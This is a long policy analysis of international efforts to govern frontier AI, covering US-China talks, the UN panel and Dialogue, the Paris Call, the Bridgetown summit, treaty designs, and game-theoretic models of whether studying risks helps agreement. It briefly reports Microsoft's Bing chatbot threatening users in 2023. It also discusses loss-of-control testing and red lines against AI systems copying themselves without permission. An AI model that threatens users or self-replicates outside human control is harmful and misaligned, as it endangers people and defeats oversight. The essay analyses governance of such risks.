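Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the two countries' relationship allows. He argued that the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This gives both sides a reason to avoid limits. China would risk locking itself into second place, and the United States would give up the chance to extend its lead in return for a promise it could not easily verify.

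McGuire nevertheless sees some value in the dialogue as a confidence-building measure, meaning a step that makes each side's behaviour less alarming to the other without reducing either side's power. Sisson, who expected no breakthrough in November, thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University had a more limited goal, which he considered realistic, of beginning a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

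These hopes have some support. If Bessent's account is right, the stated scope of human control grew from nuclear weapons in Lima in 2024 to military decisions more broadly in Shenzhen in 2026. However, both commitments are about how armed forces use AI. Neither would stop a company from training a more capable model, and they are weak evidence that a later commitment would.

The American government has been clear that it does not want such a step. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supported dialogue but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported that Trump told leaders in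 Shenzhen that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and that the United States would not allow "globalist regulation" or anything else that would "control or stifle" it.

Bessent also distinguished talking from competing, saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that are being used in cyberattacks. Three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. Export controls are the closest thing to a limit on frontier AI between the two countries, but the United States imposes them on China without its agreement.

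Xi's public remarks do not support Trump's claim that leaving AI where it is was "China's position also". At the White House, Xi spoke of a responsibility to "develop and manage AI for good", and his government describes the dialogue as an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In June, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said AI should not become a field of confrontation among major powers, as Zhao reported in *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation* (2026).

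None of this is an offer to slow AI development. A government can support the principle of "human control" without changing anything its companies do. Xi has also urged countries to use open-source AI and promised to help developing nations build their own capabilities, warning that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". A strict limit on the most capable systems would fit poorly with that policy, because nobody can recall an open-source model once others have downloaded it.

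So far, the evidence best supports the view that the talks do not affect the competition. That could change if the governments begin to exchange testing methods, as Bessent said he expected. Each would have to reveal something about what it can measure, and any later limit on dangerous capabilities would need measurements that both sides accept.

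## How findings are meant to reach negotiators

American and Chinese officials exchange their evidence on AI mostly in private, while the UN has a published procedure. Each year the UN Panel presents its report at the UN Dialogue, and the meeting's two co-chairs summarise the discussion. In 2027 the co-chairs will also consult governments on "common understandings" about AI governance, which then go to a review of the Global Digital Compact. A finding can be dropped at any of these stages, and even if it reaches the review, governments are not obliged to negotiate a limit.

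### From the panel's report to the 2027 review

The table shows the procedure set out in UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 and adds one step that a binding limit would need.

| Stage | When | What happens | Who can stop a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's annual report | Before May 2027 | Members agree a text that recommends nothing | The members, or donors who withdraw their money |
| UN Dialogue | 3–4 May 2027 | Governments, companies and civil society hear the report and discuss AI governance | Co-chairs, who choose the main topics |
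| Co-chairs' summary | After the Dialogue | Co-chairs write up the discussion | Co-chairs, by leaving the finding out |
| "Common understandings" | 2027, no fixed date | Co-chairs consult governments and seek agreement | Probably any determined government |
| Review of the Compact | Assembly session that opens in September 2027 | Governments take the understandings as one input | Governments, by ignoring them |
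| Treaty negotiations | Not planned | Governments would first have to agree to open them | Any state, for itself, by refusing to join |

The president of the Assembly appointed the 2027 co-chairs on 16 October 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, both ambassadors to the UN. Governments do not have to approve the co-chairs' summary, so they cannot delete findings from it, but a government that dislikes the summary can say it never agreed to it.

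A finding about frontier AI is most likely to stall when governments negotiate the "common understandings". The co-chairs must hold consultations "to agree" on them, but the Assembly set no rule for deciding when governments have agreed. UN diplomats usually aim for consensus in such cases, which lets a single delegation delay or weaken a sentence. The understandings also need only cover "priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance", so governments could list topics such as safety, capacity and human rights without saying what to do about them.

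The procedure is slow, too. The panel published its first report in July 2026, and the Assembly session that will review the Compact opens 14 months later. By then the report's account of what AI can do will be well out of date. The panel's 2027 report will be more current, but the co-chairs will have only a few months to turn it into something governments accept.

The UN Dialogue may not continue after 2027. At a Brookings discussion in July 2026, some specialists pointed out that panel members have three-year terms, while the Dialogue is certain to meet only once more. The resolution calls the Dialogue annual, but it sets a venue only for 2026 and 2027 and leaves the Dialogue's future to the review. Governments could therefore end the meeting at which the panel presents its findings while the panel continues to write them.

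### What governments did with the first report

The first UN Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, had far broader participation than any earlier AI summit. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in a debate on AI before, as Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reported.

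Guterres told the opening session that the panel would supply the evidence and that the Dialogue "must now give the world direction", according to the United Nations. IISD (2026), a Canadian research institute that reports on UN meetings, lists his four priorities as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Red lines here are things that no AI system may do or that nobody may use AI for.

The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, observed four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

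- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI, so poorer countries need investment and cooperation.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
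- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is a suitable place to bring existing initiatives together.

The four points emphasize capacity and omit red lines. They barely reflect the panel's central warning, that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, and diplomats could have written all of them without the panel's findings.

Governments showed little sign of using particular findings. The European Commission's Roberto Viola, who spoke for the EU, stressed the need for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. This was an argument for having a panel, and it did not depend on what the panel had found. The American delegate talked mainly about adoption and growth. Several participants in the Brookings discussion thought the report had at least helped the UN to talk about safety and security as well as capacity-building.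 Others found the Geneva discussion abstract and the way forward unclear.

The consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions over six months, help to explain this result. Governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Most of these governments have no frontier developer to regulate, and a ministry without computing power or trained staff can do little with a warning about one, so their ranking does not necessarily show indifference to the risks. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, asked for money and measurable progress on commitments that governments had already made.

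One of the panel's next briefs may be more useful to negotiators. Brookings reports that the brief will cover how well different governance instruments work. The panel found little evidence on that question in July.

### The Paris Call for AI Security

Smaller groups of governments have agreed on more detailed texts. On 9 November, Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants, some by video, to continue talks that leaders and AI companies had begun at the G7 summit in June. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, along with the US Treasury secretary. Executives from seven companies took part, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral AI.

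The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Security. Its signatories promise to set up a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, building on the work of the international network of AI institutes. The tests are to focus on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and on loss of control. Developers also commit to giving qualified outside experts the means to evaluate their models and to having a way to shut the models down. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

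The most useful promise for a scientific panel is to publish evaluation results in standard formats in a single public repository. But the promise excludes sensitive results, and results on hacking and biological weapons are the most likely to count as sensitive. Negotiators would need these to set a limit on dangerous capabilities.

Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's communiqué gives no timetable or penalties. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The signatories agreed to strengthen existing mechanisms for reporting incidents and to study whether to create a new one.

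By 23 November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call, according to figures from Macron reported by dpa-AFX. Neither report of the Paris meeting says that the United States signed, although its Treasury secretary attended, and ABC Color mentions no Chinese participant. Macron argued that accepting the call's principles should be a condition for market access, which would mean that developers could lose money by refusing. So far this is a proposal in a video message, and each government that signed would have to write it into law.

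### The Bridgetown summit

Macron sent that message to the special summit on AI safety in Barbados, which Guterres hosted with Mia Mottley on 23 November. In his speech, Guterres called on states "to develop within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks that would be "globally inclusive and principles-based", as Arab News quotes him, and "backed by independent and credible oversight". The call from Bridgetown that he announced to reporters at the close was weaker. According to dpa-AFX, it asked states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", which a government could do by attending one meeting.

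Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had already described the contents to Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. States would use common terms, run comparable evaluations, share lessons from serious incidents and near misses, and build their own capacity to test models. They might insure against the remaining risks. Gill also wanted to widen the subject, because AI can cause harm wherever people deploy it without safeguards, including far from the frontier. Most of this is better-organised joint study. The promised oversight would be new, but neither man said who would carry it out or what they could do to a developer that failed.

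The summit's closing statement is a political appeal by its two hosts, so countries did not endorse it merely by sending a delegation. Berliner Zeitung found it unclear who would formally join and saw no evidence of commitments from the United States or China. Head Topics had reported before the meeting that the United States would send a senior diplomat and that Chinese experts were also expected, but neither government is reported to have promised anything there.

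Support was easier to find among governments and companies that had already backed similar appeals. Norway and Finland were due to send ministers, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety". In the same remarks, he asked for faster adoption of AI in poorer countries. Guterres has proposed a fund for that purpose, with a goal of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the closing statement names no donors.

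Mottley made the most concrete demands. She said an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados, and that her government should be able to switch off a system it has bought, as a condition of the purchase. Like Macron's idea, this relies on the buyer's power over the seller. France can use that power as part of the EU market, but a developer could decline to sell to Barbados. Small countries would have a better chance if they agreed to put the same conditions in their contracts.

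Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to continue work on the framework. Gill named three occasions to do so in 2027: the UN Dialogue in May, an AI summit in Switzerland in June, and the G20 summit in Manchester in December. The Manchester summit comes just after the one-year deadline.

### China's organisation and the companies' proposals

China is building a separate institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies later that year. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, with Shanghai as its provisional seat, according to Brookings. The agreement could make the organisation more secure than the UN Dialogue, since the Assembly will decide in 2027 whether to keep the Dialogue.

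Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for deeper cooperation on innovation. That may appeal to the governments that put capacity-building first in Geneva, but it does not suggest a forum for agreeing limits. The organisation could still affect the chances of a limit, because if developing countries get computing power and training through Shanghai, they will have less reason to put diplomatic effort into the UN's procedure. The United States also has its own group. In June 2026 it signed a joint statement with 34 other countries in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI.

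Some companies want more coordination than these governments do. At the G7 summit in June, Altman asked for an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing", SecurityWeek reported. In September, Amodei went further and called for companies to coordinate the pace of frontier development, with global cooperation to follow. Employees of AI companies have made similar appeals. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic think industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could prevent a race to the bottom.

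Negotiators can infer from these proposals that some developers might accept a limit that also applied to their rivals. But those developers are among the leaders, and a common pace would help them stay ahead. Competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing on a pace without a government's permission. The industry is also divided. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed.

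### Three ways to tie limits to findings

Governments could link the study of frontier AI risks to binding limits loosely, as they do now, or much more tightly. The table gives one proposal for each of three designs, and a fourth proposal that falls between them.

| Design | Proposal | Trigger | What follows | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report with no consequence | UN Panel, by the General Assembly (2025) | The calendar | A discussion | Nobody has to respond |
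| Framework convention with later protocols | Convention on global AI challenges, by Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024) | Governments decide to negotiate a protocol | Limits for states that ratify it | States with the most to lose can stay out |
| Threshold that convenes states | New UN-backed institution, by the leaders of Norway and Finland (2026) | A model crosses a capability threshold | A meeting | States still have to agree at the meeting |
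| Limit agreed in advance | Conditional treaty, by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) | A developer crosses a computing threshold | Compulsory audits and, if the risk is too high, a pause | The threshold may miss dangerous systems |

A report that requires no follow-up is the easiest of these arrangements to set up. The UN Panel won 117 votes partly because countries risked little by supporting it. Its findings can influence domestic laws, but they cannot start an international negotiation by themselves.

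Duncan Cass-Beggs, Stephen Clare and two colleagues proposed a framework convention on AI through the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Its main advantage is that states would already have a treaty, regular meetings and a secretariat when the evidence becomes alarming, rather than having to create them during a crisis. But findings would not change any state's obligations until governments ratified a protocol, and the Council of Europe's experience suggests that even the initial treaty could take too long, given the pace of the technology.

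Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose that governments agree on the limit before anyone reaches it. Under their treaty, a developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit to audits of the model, its security and the company's management. An international network of AI institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. Governments would do their hardest bargaining before they know whose company will be the first to face a pause. Once a company has a dangerous and very profitable model, its government has a strong reason to argue that the evidence is inconclusive.

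Choosing what to measure is difficult. Inspectors can estimate computing power before training begins, and a company can hardly hide a very large data centre. However, developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a threshold that catches every dangerous model in 2027 may miss some in 2029. A threshold based on tested abilities would follow the danger more closely, but developers would have to build a model before anyone could test whether it crossed the threshold. Scores also depend on how testers instruct the model, as the institutes' pilot exercise showed, and a government whose leading company had just failed a test would surely question the instructions.

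Under the call from the leaders of Norway and Finland, which the President of the Republic of Finland published, crossing a threshold leads only to a meeting of states, so a disputed measurement matters less. By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, up from 22 leaders at the launch. Guterres welcomed the idea on its first day, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The advantage over the UN Dialogue is that governments would meet in response to a dangerous new model rather than on a date in May.

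Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison works for verification, since the agency's inspectors check whether states divert nuclear material to weapons. But governments had to negotiate and join a separate treaty to ban acquiring those weapons. Without such a treaty, an AI agency could report that a model had crossed a threshold but would have no rule to enforce.

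Some red lines could work without a capability threshold. Governments could ban AI from launching nuclear weapons without measuring how capable the system is, but a ban on systems that can copy themselves without permission would need a test and someone with enough access to run it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, backed in September 2025 by more than 300 prominent figures, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award, asked governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Governments had reached no such agreement when the Bridgetown summit closed, five weeks before that deadline.

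Combining these designs looks more practical than using any one alone. A framework convention could require governments to open talks on a protocol within, say, 60 days of a model crossing a threshold. They would have to negotiate but not accept a particular limit. This is more than governments have agreed to so far, but less than Scholefield, Martin and Barten ask for.

A worldwide treaty would also need a quick way to change its computing threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can adjust the computing threshold for the most powerful models without a new law, although the European Parliament and the member states can object. For a treaty, the United States and China would have to give a similar power to a body in which other countries could outvote them.

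## Whether learning more helps states agree: models and experiments

Governments that study AI risks before they negotiate limits usually assume that better evidence will make agreement easier. Scholars of international cooperation have long disagreed about whether it does. In 1989 Richard Cooper, drawing on the history of public health, argued that countries solve a common problem together only after most of the uncertainty has gone. In 1994 Oran Young argued that they agree more easily while nobody knows who will win or lose.

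*Learning and international environmental agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008) uses a mathematical model of climate treaties and finds that learning usually makes the outcome worse. New information can leave a state in a negotiation worse off because the state is also affected by how other states respond to it, whereas someone who decides alone can ignore the information and so can't be worse off for having it.

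### An agreement among ten states

Suppose that ten states each decide whether to hold back, for example by not training AI systems above a certain capability. A state that holds back loses 1 in profits and influence, and the lower risk gives every state, itself included, a benefit of g, which is between 0.1 and 1. No state will hold back alone, because it would lose 1 and gain only g. But all ten would gain if they all held back, because each state's restraint is worth 10 × g to the group, which is more than 1.

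In the model, each state first decides whether to join an agreement, and the members then decide together whether to hold back. If k members hold back, each gains k × g and gives up 1, so they hold back only if k × g is at least 1. The stable number of members is the smallest k that meets this condition.

If g is 0.36, that number is three. Each member gives up 1 and gets 3 × 0.36 = 1.08. If one of them left, the other two would each get only 0.72 for giving up 1, so they would stop holding back. The state that left would then keep 1 but lose 1.08. A fourth state has no reason to join, because it would give up 1 to get an extra 0.36. The agreement is therefore self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

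The total gain over no agreement is k × (10g − 1), or 3 × 2.6 = 7.8 here. The seven outsiders get 7.56 of this and the three members share 0.24. If all ten states held back, the gain would be 26, but that agreement would unravel because any one state could leave and the others would keep holding back.

As the danger grows, the stable agreement has fewer members. When g is high, restraint is worthwhile for even a small group of members, and other states can rely on them without joining. Kolstad and Ulph call this discouraging, because agreements achieve the smallest share of the possible gain when the problem is most serious.

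### Agreeing before or after the study

Now suppose nobody knows g. It is equally likely to be 0.12, a mild danger, or 0.6, a severe one, so the average is 0.36. A study will reveal the true value, and states can join an agreement before or after they see the results. They could also join before the study but decide afterwards whether to hold back.

| Order of events | Mild danger (g = 0.12) | Severe danger (g = 0.6) | Average members | Average gain |
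|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree and act before the study | 3 members, gain 0.6 | 3 members, gain 15 | 3 | 7.8 |
| Study before agreeing | 9 members, gain 1.8 | 2 members, gain 10 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Join, then study, then decide whether to hold back | 2 members, gain 0 | 2 members, gain 10 | 2 | 5.0 |
| All ten hold back (not stable) | 10 members, gain 2 | 10 members, gain 50 | 10 | 26 |

If states study first, the agreement has more members on average but achieves less. When the danger is mild, nine states join, but each state's restraint produces a net gain of only 0.2 for the world. When the danger is severe, the net gain is 5 per state, but only two states join. States that agree before the study can't adjust membership to the danger, so three join, based on the average case. If the danger turns out to be severe, the third member adds more than the six extra members that join when a study finds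 the danger mild.

The example matches Kolstad and Ulph's proof that full learning before states join raises expected membership and lowers expected total benefit. They credit the membership finding to a 2007 paper by Kolstad and the benefit finding to a 2004 paper by Ulph. They also cite a first attempt to apply the idea to an empirical climate model, which gave it limited support.

The third row of the table resembles a conditional AI treaty, in which states sign up now and restrict development only if the evidence points to severe danger. This arrangement does worst in the table because a third member would leave, knowing that the other two would still hold back if the danger were severe. However, if the mild case has a probability of at least five in six, an agreement of nine members also becomes stable. At nine in ten, the nine-member agreement yields an average gain of 6.1, compared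 with 4.1 for agreeing before the study. A conditional treaty could therefore suit a danger that most governments think improbable, provided they settle on the nine-member agreement rather than the two-member one, which also remains stable.

None of these rankings holds for every set of numbers. If g is equally likely to be 0.36 or 0.66, studying first does better, by 9.5 to 8.2, because the number of member states must be a whole number, and at the average g of 0.51 two members are already enough. Kolstad and Ulph rule out such cases by assuming that the uncertainty is large.

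Attitudes to risk can also reverse the result. A government that strongly fears the worst case will behave as if g were close to 0.6, even before any study. Two members are then enough to sustain an agreement, and agreeing early yields an average gain of 5.2, less than the 5.9 from studying first. Such fear may describe some governments' view of AI better than the model's assumption that states care only about averages.

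### The veil of uncertainty

In the cases so far, every state has faced the same danger. A study may also show that some states would gain from a limit and others would lose. *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad, 2003) separates uncertainty about the problem itself from uncertainty about how its costs and benefits are divided among states.

Young's argument concerns the second kind. Suppose a limit would bring three states a total benefit of 6. Before the study, each expects 2 and has reason to sign. The study then shows that two will gain 5 each and the third will lose 4. The total is still 6, but the third state now refuses. Economists call the earlier ignorance a veil of uncertainty.

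Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, modelled this idea with three countries. All three join an agreement if they negotiate before they know how much each will benefit, but at most two join if they negotiate afterwards. Na and Shin concluded that better scientific information may have a negative value for society. Kolstad, in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, similarly found that uncertainty made agreement easier, as measured by how much states would have to pay each other to make an agreement worthwhile for all of them.

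The finding about three countries is weaker than it looks. As Kolstad and Ulph point out, no more than three countries ever join an agreement in that type of model, so full membership was possible only because the model had just three countries. Fujita extended the model to any number of countries in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements* and found that it made no significant difference whether they negotiated before or after learning.

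In *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, Finus and Pintassilgo also allowed for more countries and for uncertainty about the costs of restraint. They proposed that winners pay losers, which can reduce the harm from learning and may even make learning beneficial. In the example above, the two winners could each give the third state 3, leaving all three with 2.

Payments would be harder to arrange for AI than for pollution. The United States would have to believe that a payment could make up for losing its lead over China, and much of what it hopes to gain from that lead is military. A study would also reveal little about who would lose most from a limit, because American and Chinese companies already know they are ahead. It is less clear which countries would suffer most if an AI system got out of control, so a study could make agreement somewhat harder by showing that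 one of the two leaders had little to fear.

### Experiments with a danger threshold

In these models, every bit of restraint helps a little. States may behave differently if crossing a threshold would cause a catastrophe. In the economist Scott Barrett's theory, developed for climate change, the threat of catastrophe enforces an agreement if states know where the threshold is and crossing it would be bad enough. A state that cut its contribution would then bring the catastrophe on itself.

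Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this on groups of ten students. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they reported that fear of crossing a known threshold made cooperation almost certain, even when players didn't know how much they would lose. Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the threshold was.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, ran a further experiment with 500 students in Magdeburg, again in groups of ten, to find out how much uncertainty was too much. Each player could buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips to reach the threshold, every player lost €15. Players first announced a group target and a personal pledge, neither binding, and then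 bought chips once.

All five versions of the game had an average threshold of 150 chips, and ten groups played each version. In four of the versions, the players knew only a range for the threshold, and a computer drew the actual number at the end.

| Threshold, in chips | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
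| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10; the other six had a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None; one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

The theory had predicted a break between the second and third rows. A player who buys one fewer expensive chip saves €0.95, the price minus the player's own €0.05 return. If the group is aiming for the top of a range 10 chips wide, the missing chip raises the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of €1.50, so the player does better to buy it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the expected loss is €0.75, less than the saving, so the player does better to keep the money. The expected loss equals the saving when the range is €15 ÷ €0.95, or about 15.8, chips wide.

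This is the best experimental evidence in favour of studying first, but the study has to bring the uncertainty below the dividing line. Even narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20, which would be a great scientific achievement, would not have saved any of the groups in this game.

The players knew the range from the start, whereas governments would learn it during negotiations. Hurlstone, White and Newell therefore had 240 people play ten rounds in groups of six (*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, 2025). Each player had $40 and could put up to $4 a round into a common account. If the group fell short of the threshold, each player lost 90% of their remaining money.

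Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the less informed groups unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132.

The wider range made little difference. Groups given it had a 38% chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42% for groups that received no news. The narrower range raised contributions in the second half of the game to about the level of groups that had known the threshold all along. It also raised the chance of avoiding the loss to 61%, but with only ten groups of each kind, this difference could be due to luck. Only two of the ten groups with the narrower range contributed the $132 that would have made them safe, although on average another $2 or so from each player would have been enough. Most groups seemed content to aim for the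 middle of the range, which left them with an even chance of the loss.

Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that a warning has to locate the threshold to within somewhere between 10% and 30% of its value. Their results agree less closely with those from Magdeburg than they say, because every group in Magdeburg failed when the range was 135 to 165 chips, which extends 10% to either side of its middle, just as their own narrow range does. The precision that states need apparently depends on what they stand to lose, what restraint costs and how often they can respond to each other, so neither experiment gives a percentage that can be applied to AI.

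Players in these games knew how likely each possible threshold was. In an earlier experiment, uncertainty was especially harmful when players did not know these probabilities. Governments are in this position with frontier AI, because nobody has a well-founded probability for the level of capability at which people would lose control of a system. Measurements of capability are also rough, because a model's score depends on how testers instruct it. Joint testing can reduce that problem, but even with better measurements, nobody would know which score is dangerous.

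### What rivals learn about each other

Competitors can also learn from a joint study how close they are to one another. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that it avoids a disaster. The teams cannot make agreements.

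The danger rises with the number of teams and their hostility to one another. More surprisingly, it also rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

In a simple case, two teams have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each considers a victory by the other as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the leader can set its safety level no higher than the size of its lead, since the other team would drop every precaution to overtake it. The lead averages one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%.

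In this case, though, the average is also 67% if each team knows only its own capability. AI companies already know roughly how good their own systems are, so learning about their rivals from a study might not add much danger on average, but it would change when the danger occurs. A leader that knew it was far ahead could be careful, whereas two teams that knew they were level would take hardly any care. This result is worrying for talks between rivals as close as the United States and China.

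The model covers only knowledge of capabilities. It leaves out studies that reveal how dangerous the technology is, which could make both teams more careful. It also leaves out treaties, and no state would accept a limit without some way of knowing what its rival was building. Governments could reduce the risk by sharing safeguard-testing methods early and reserving capability rankings for the inspectors of a later agreement. Separating the two would be difficult, because a test of hacking ability measures both a danger and a strategic advantage.

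### Where the climate models fit AI badly

Kolstad and Ulph say they built their model to understand incentives, not to predict what states will do. Several of its assumptions fit AI poorly, and they do not all bias its results in the same direction.

The model's ten states are identical, so an agreement among any three achieves as much as one among any other three. A frontier AI agreement among three states would achieve very little without the United States or China. The model also fixes the cost of restraint at 1, regardless of what other states do. In AI, a state that carries on while its rival stops may gain a decisive lead, so each new member can make staying out more tempting. A single developer outside an AI treaty might also cause the whole disaster, whereas one outsider's emissions add only a little to global warming. These differences make a limit on AI harder to agree, whether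 or not states study the risks first.

The model also assumes that restraint does the world more good than harm in both the mild and the severe case, so the study can change who joins but can't improve anyone's choice of policy. This leaves out much of the reason for studying AI risks, which is to find out which measures work. The UN Panel found little evidence on that question.

Learning can spoil an early agreement only if states would have made one, an assumption that matters even more for governments that doubt the danger. Suppose that g has a nine in ten chance of being 0.01 and a one in ten chance of being 0.6. The average is 0.069, so each state's restraint would cost 1 and bring the ten states only 0.69 in total. No state would sign without a study. If they study first, there is a one in ten chance that two states will agree and produce a gain of 10. The average gain is therefore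 1, compared with zero without the study. The American government's public position on AI is closer to this case than to the one in which three states sign before the study.

The basic version of the model has only one period, so waiting does no harm in it. Ulph's 2004 version, in which damage builds up and cannot be undone, gave broadly similar results. Studying first looks worse still if companies release dangerous systems in the meantime, particularly open models, which nobody can recall.

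Finally, the members of these agreements have no way to punish outsiders. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that states will need one wherever fear of a threshold is not enough to make them cooperate, and cite the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty. An AI treaty could similarly bar members from selling advanced chips to non-members. States that would otherwise rely on the restraint of others might then find it worthwhile to join, and the number that joined would depend less on what a study had found.

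### Evidence and delay

The models assume that states conducting a study genuinely want to learn. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that calls for more evidence can also be used to delay action. They note that industries facing rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change all argued that the science was too uncertain. They print a recent letter against a California AI bill beside statements from the tobacco and climate debates and invite readers to guess which is which.

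Similar wording is weak evidence of similar motives, because an honest sceptic would use the same words. The argument about where evidence comes from is stronger. Companies decide what to disclose. After its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and a disaster that has never happened leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before the disaster on its tenth flight in 1986, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. A government that waits for proof will therefore tend to overlook unprecedented risks and those that companies don't disclose.

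Casper and colleagues also examine who asks for evidence. In 2024, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, which argued that policymakers should hold risks to "a high evidentiary standard" before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. Five of the 17 had undisclosed ties to companies, and a note was later added to the article saying that some authors had unlisted affiliations. These ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

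The argument for studying the risks first is that premature limits may fail or address the wrong problem. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the state's AI safety bill in 2024, he said that rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to establish how much risk AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems before they write new rules. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe mean little, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against.

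The worry has substance for computing thresholds, which go out of date as developers get the same abilities from less computing power. A parliament can amend a bad threshold within a year or two, but amending a treaty may require every member to agree, and those that benefit from the mistake can refuse. States might also abandon a limit that turned out to be pointless and be less willing to accept the next one.

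Research on a single decision-maker doesn't settle whether it is worse to act too early or too late. Kolstad and Ulph review this work for climate change and find that irreversible damage is a reason to act early, while the prospect of learning can justify a looser policy now. Investment in controls can also be irreversible. With AI, a government could lift a pause within weeks, but a company might never recover the lead it lost.

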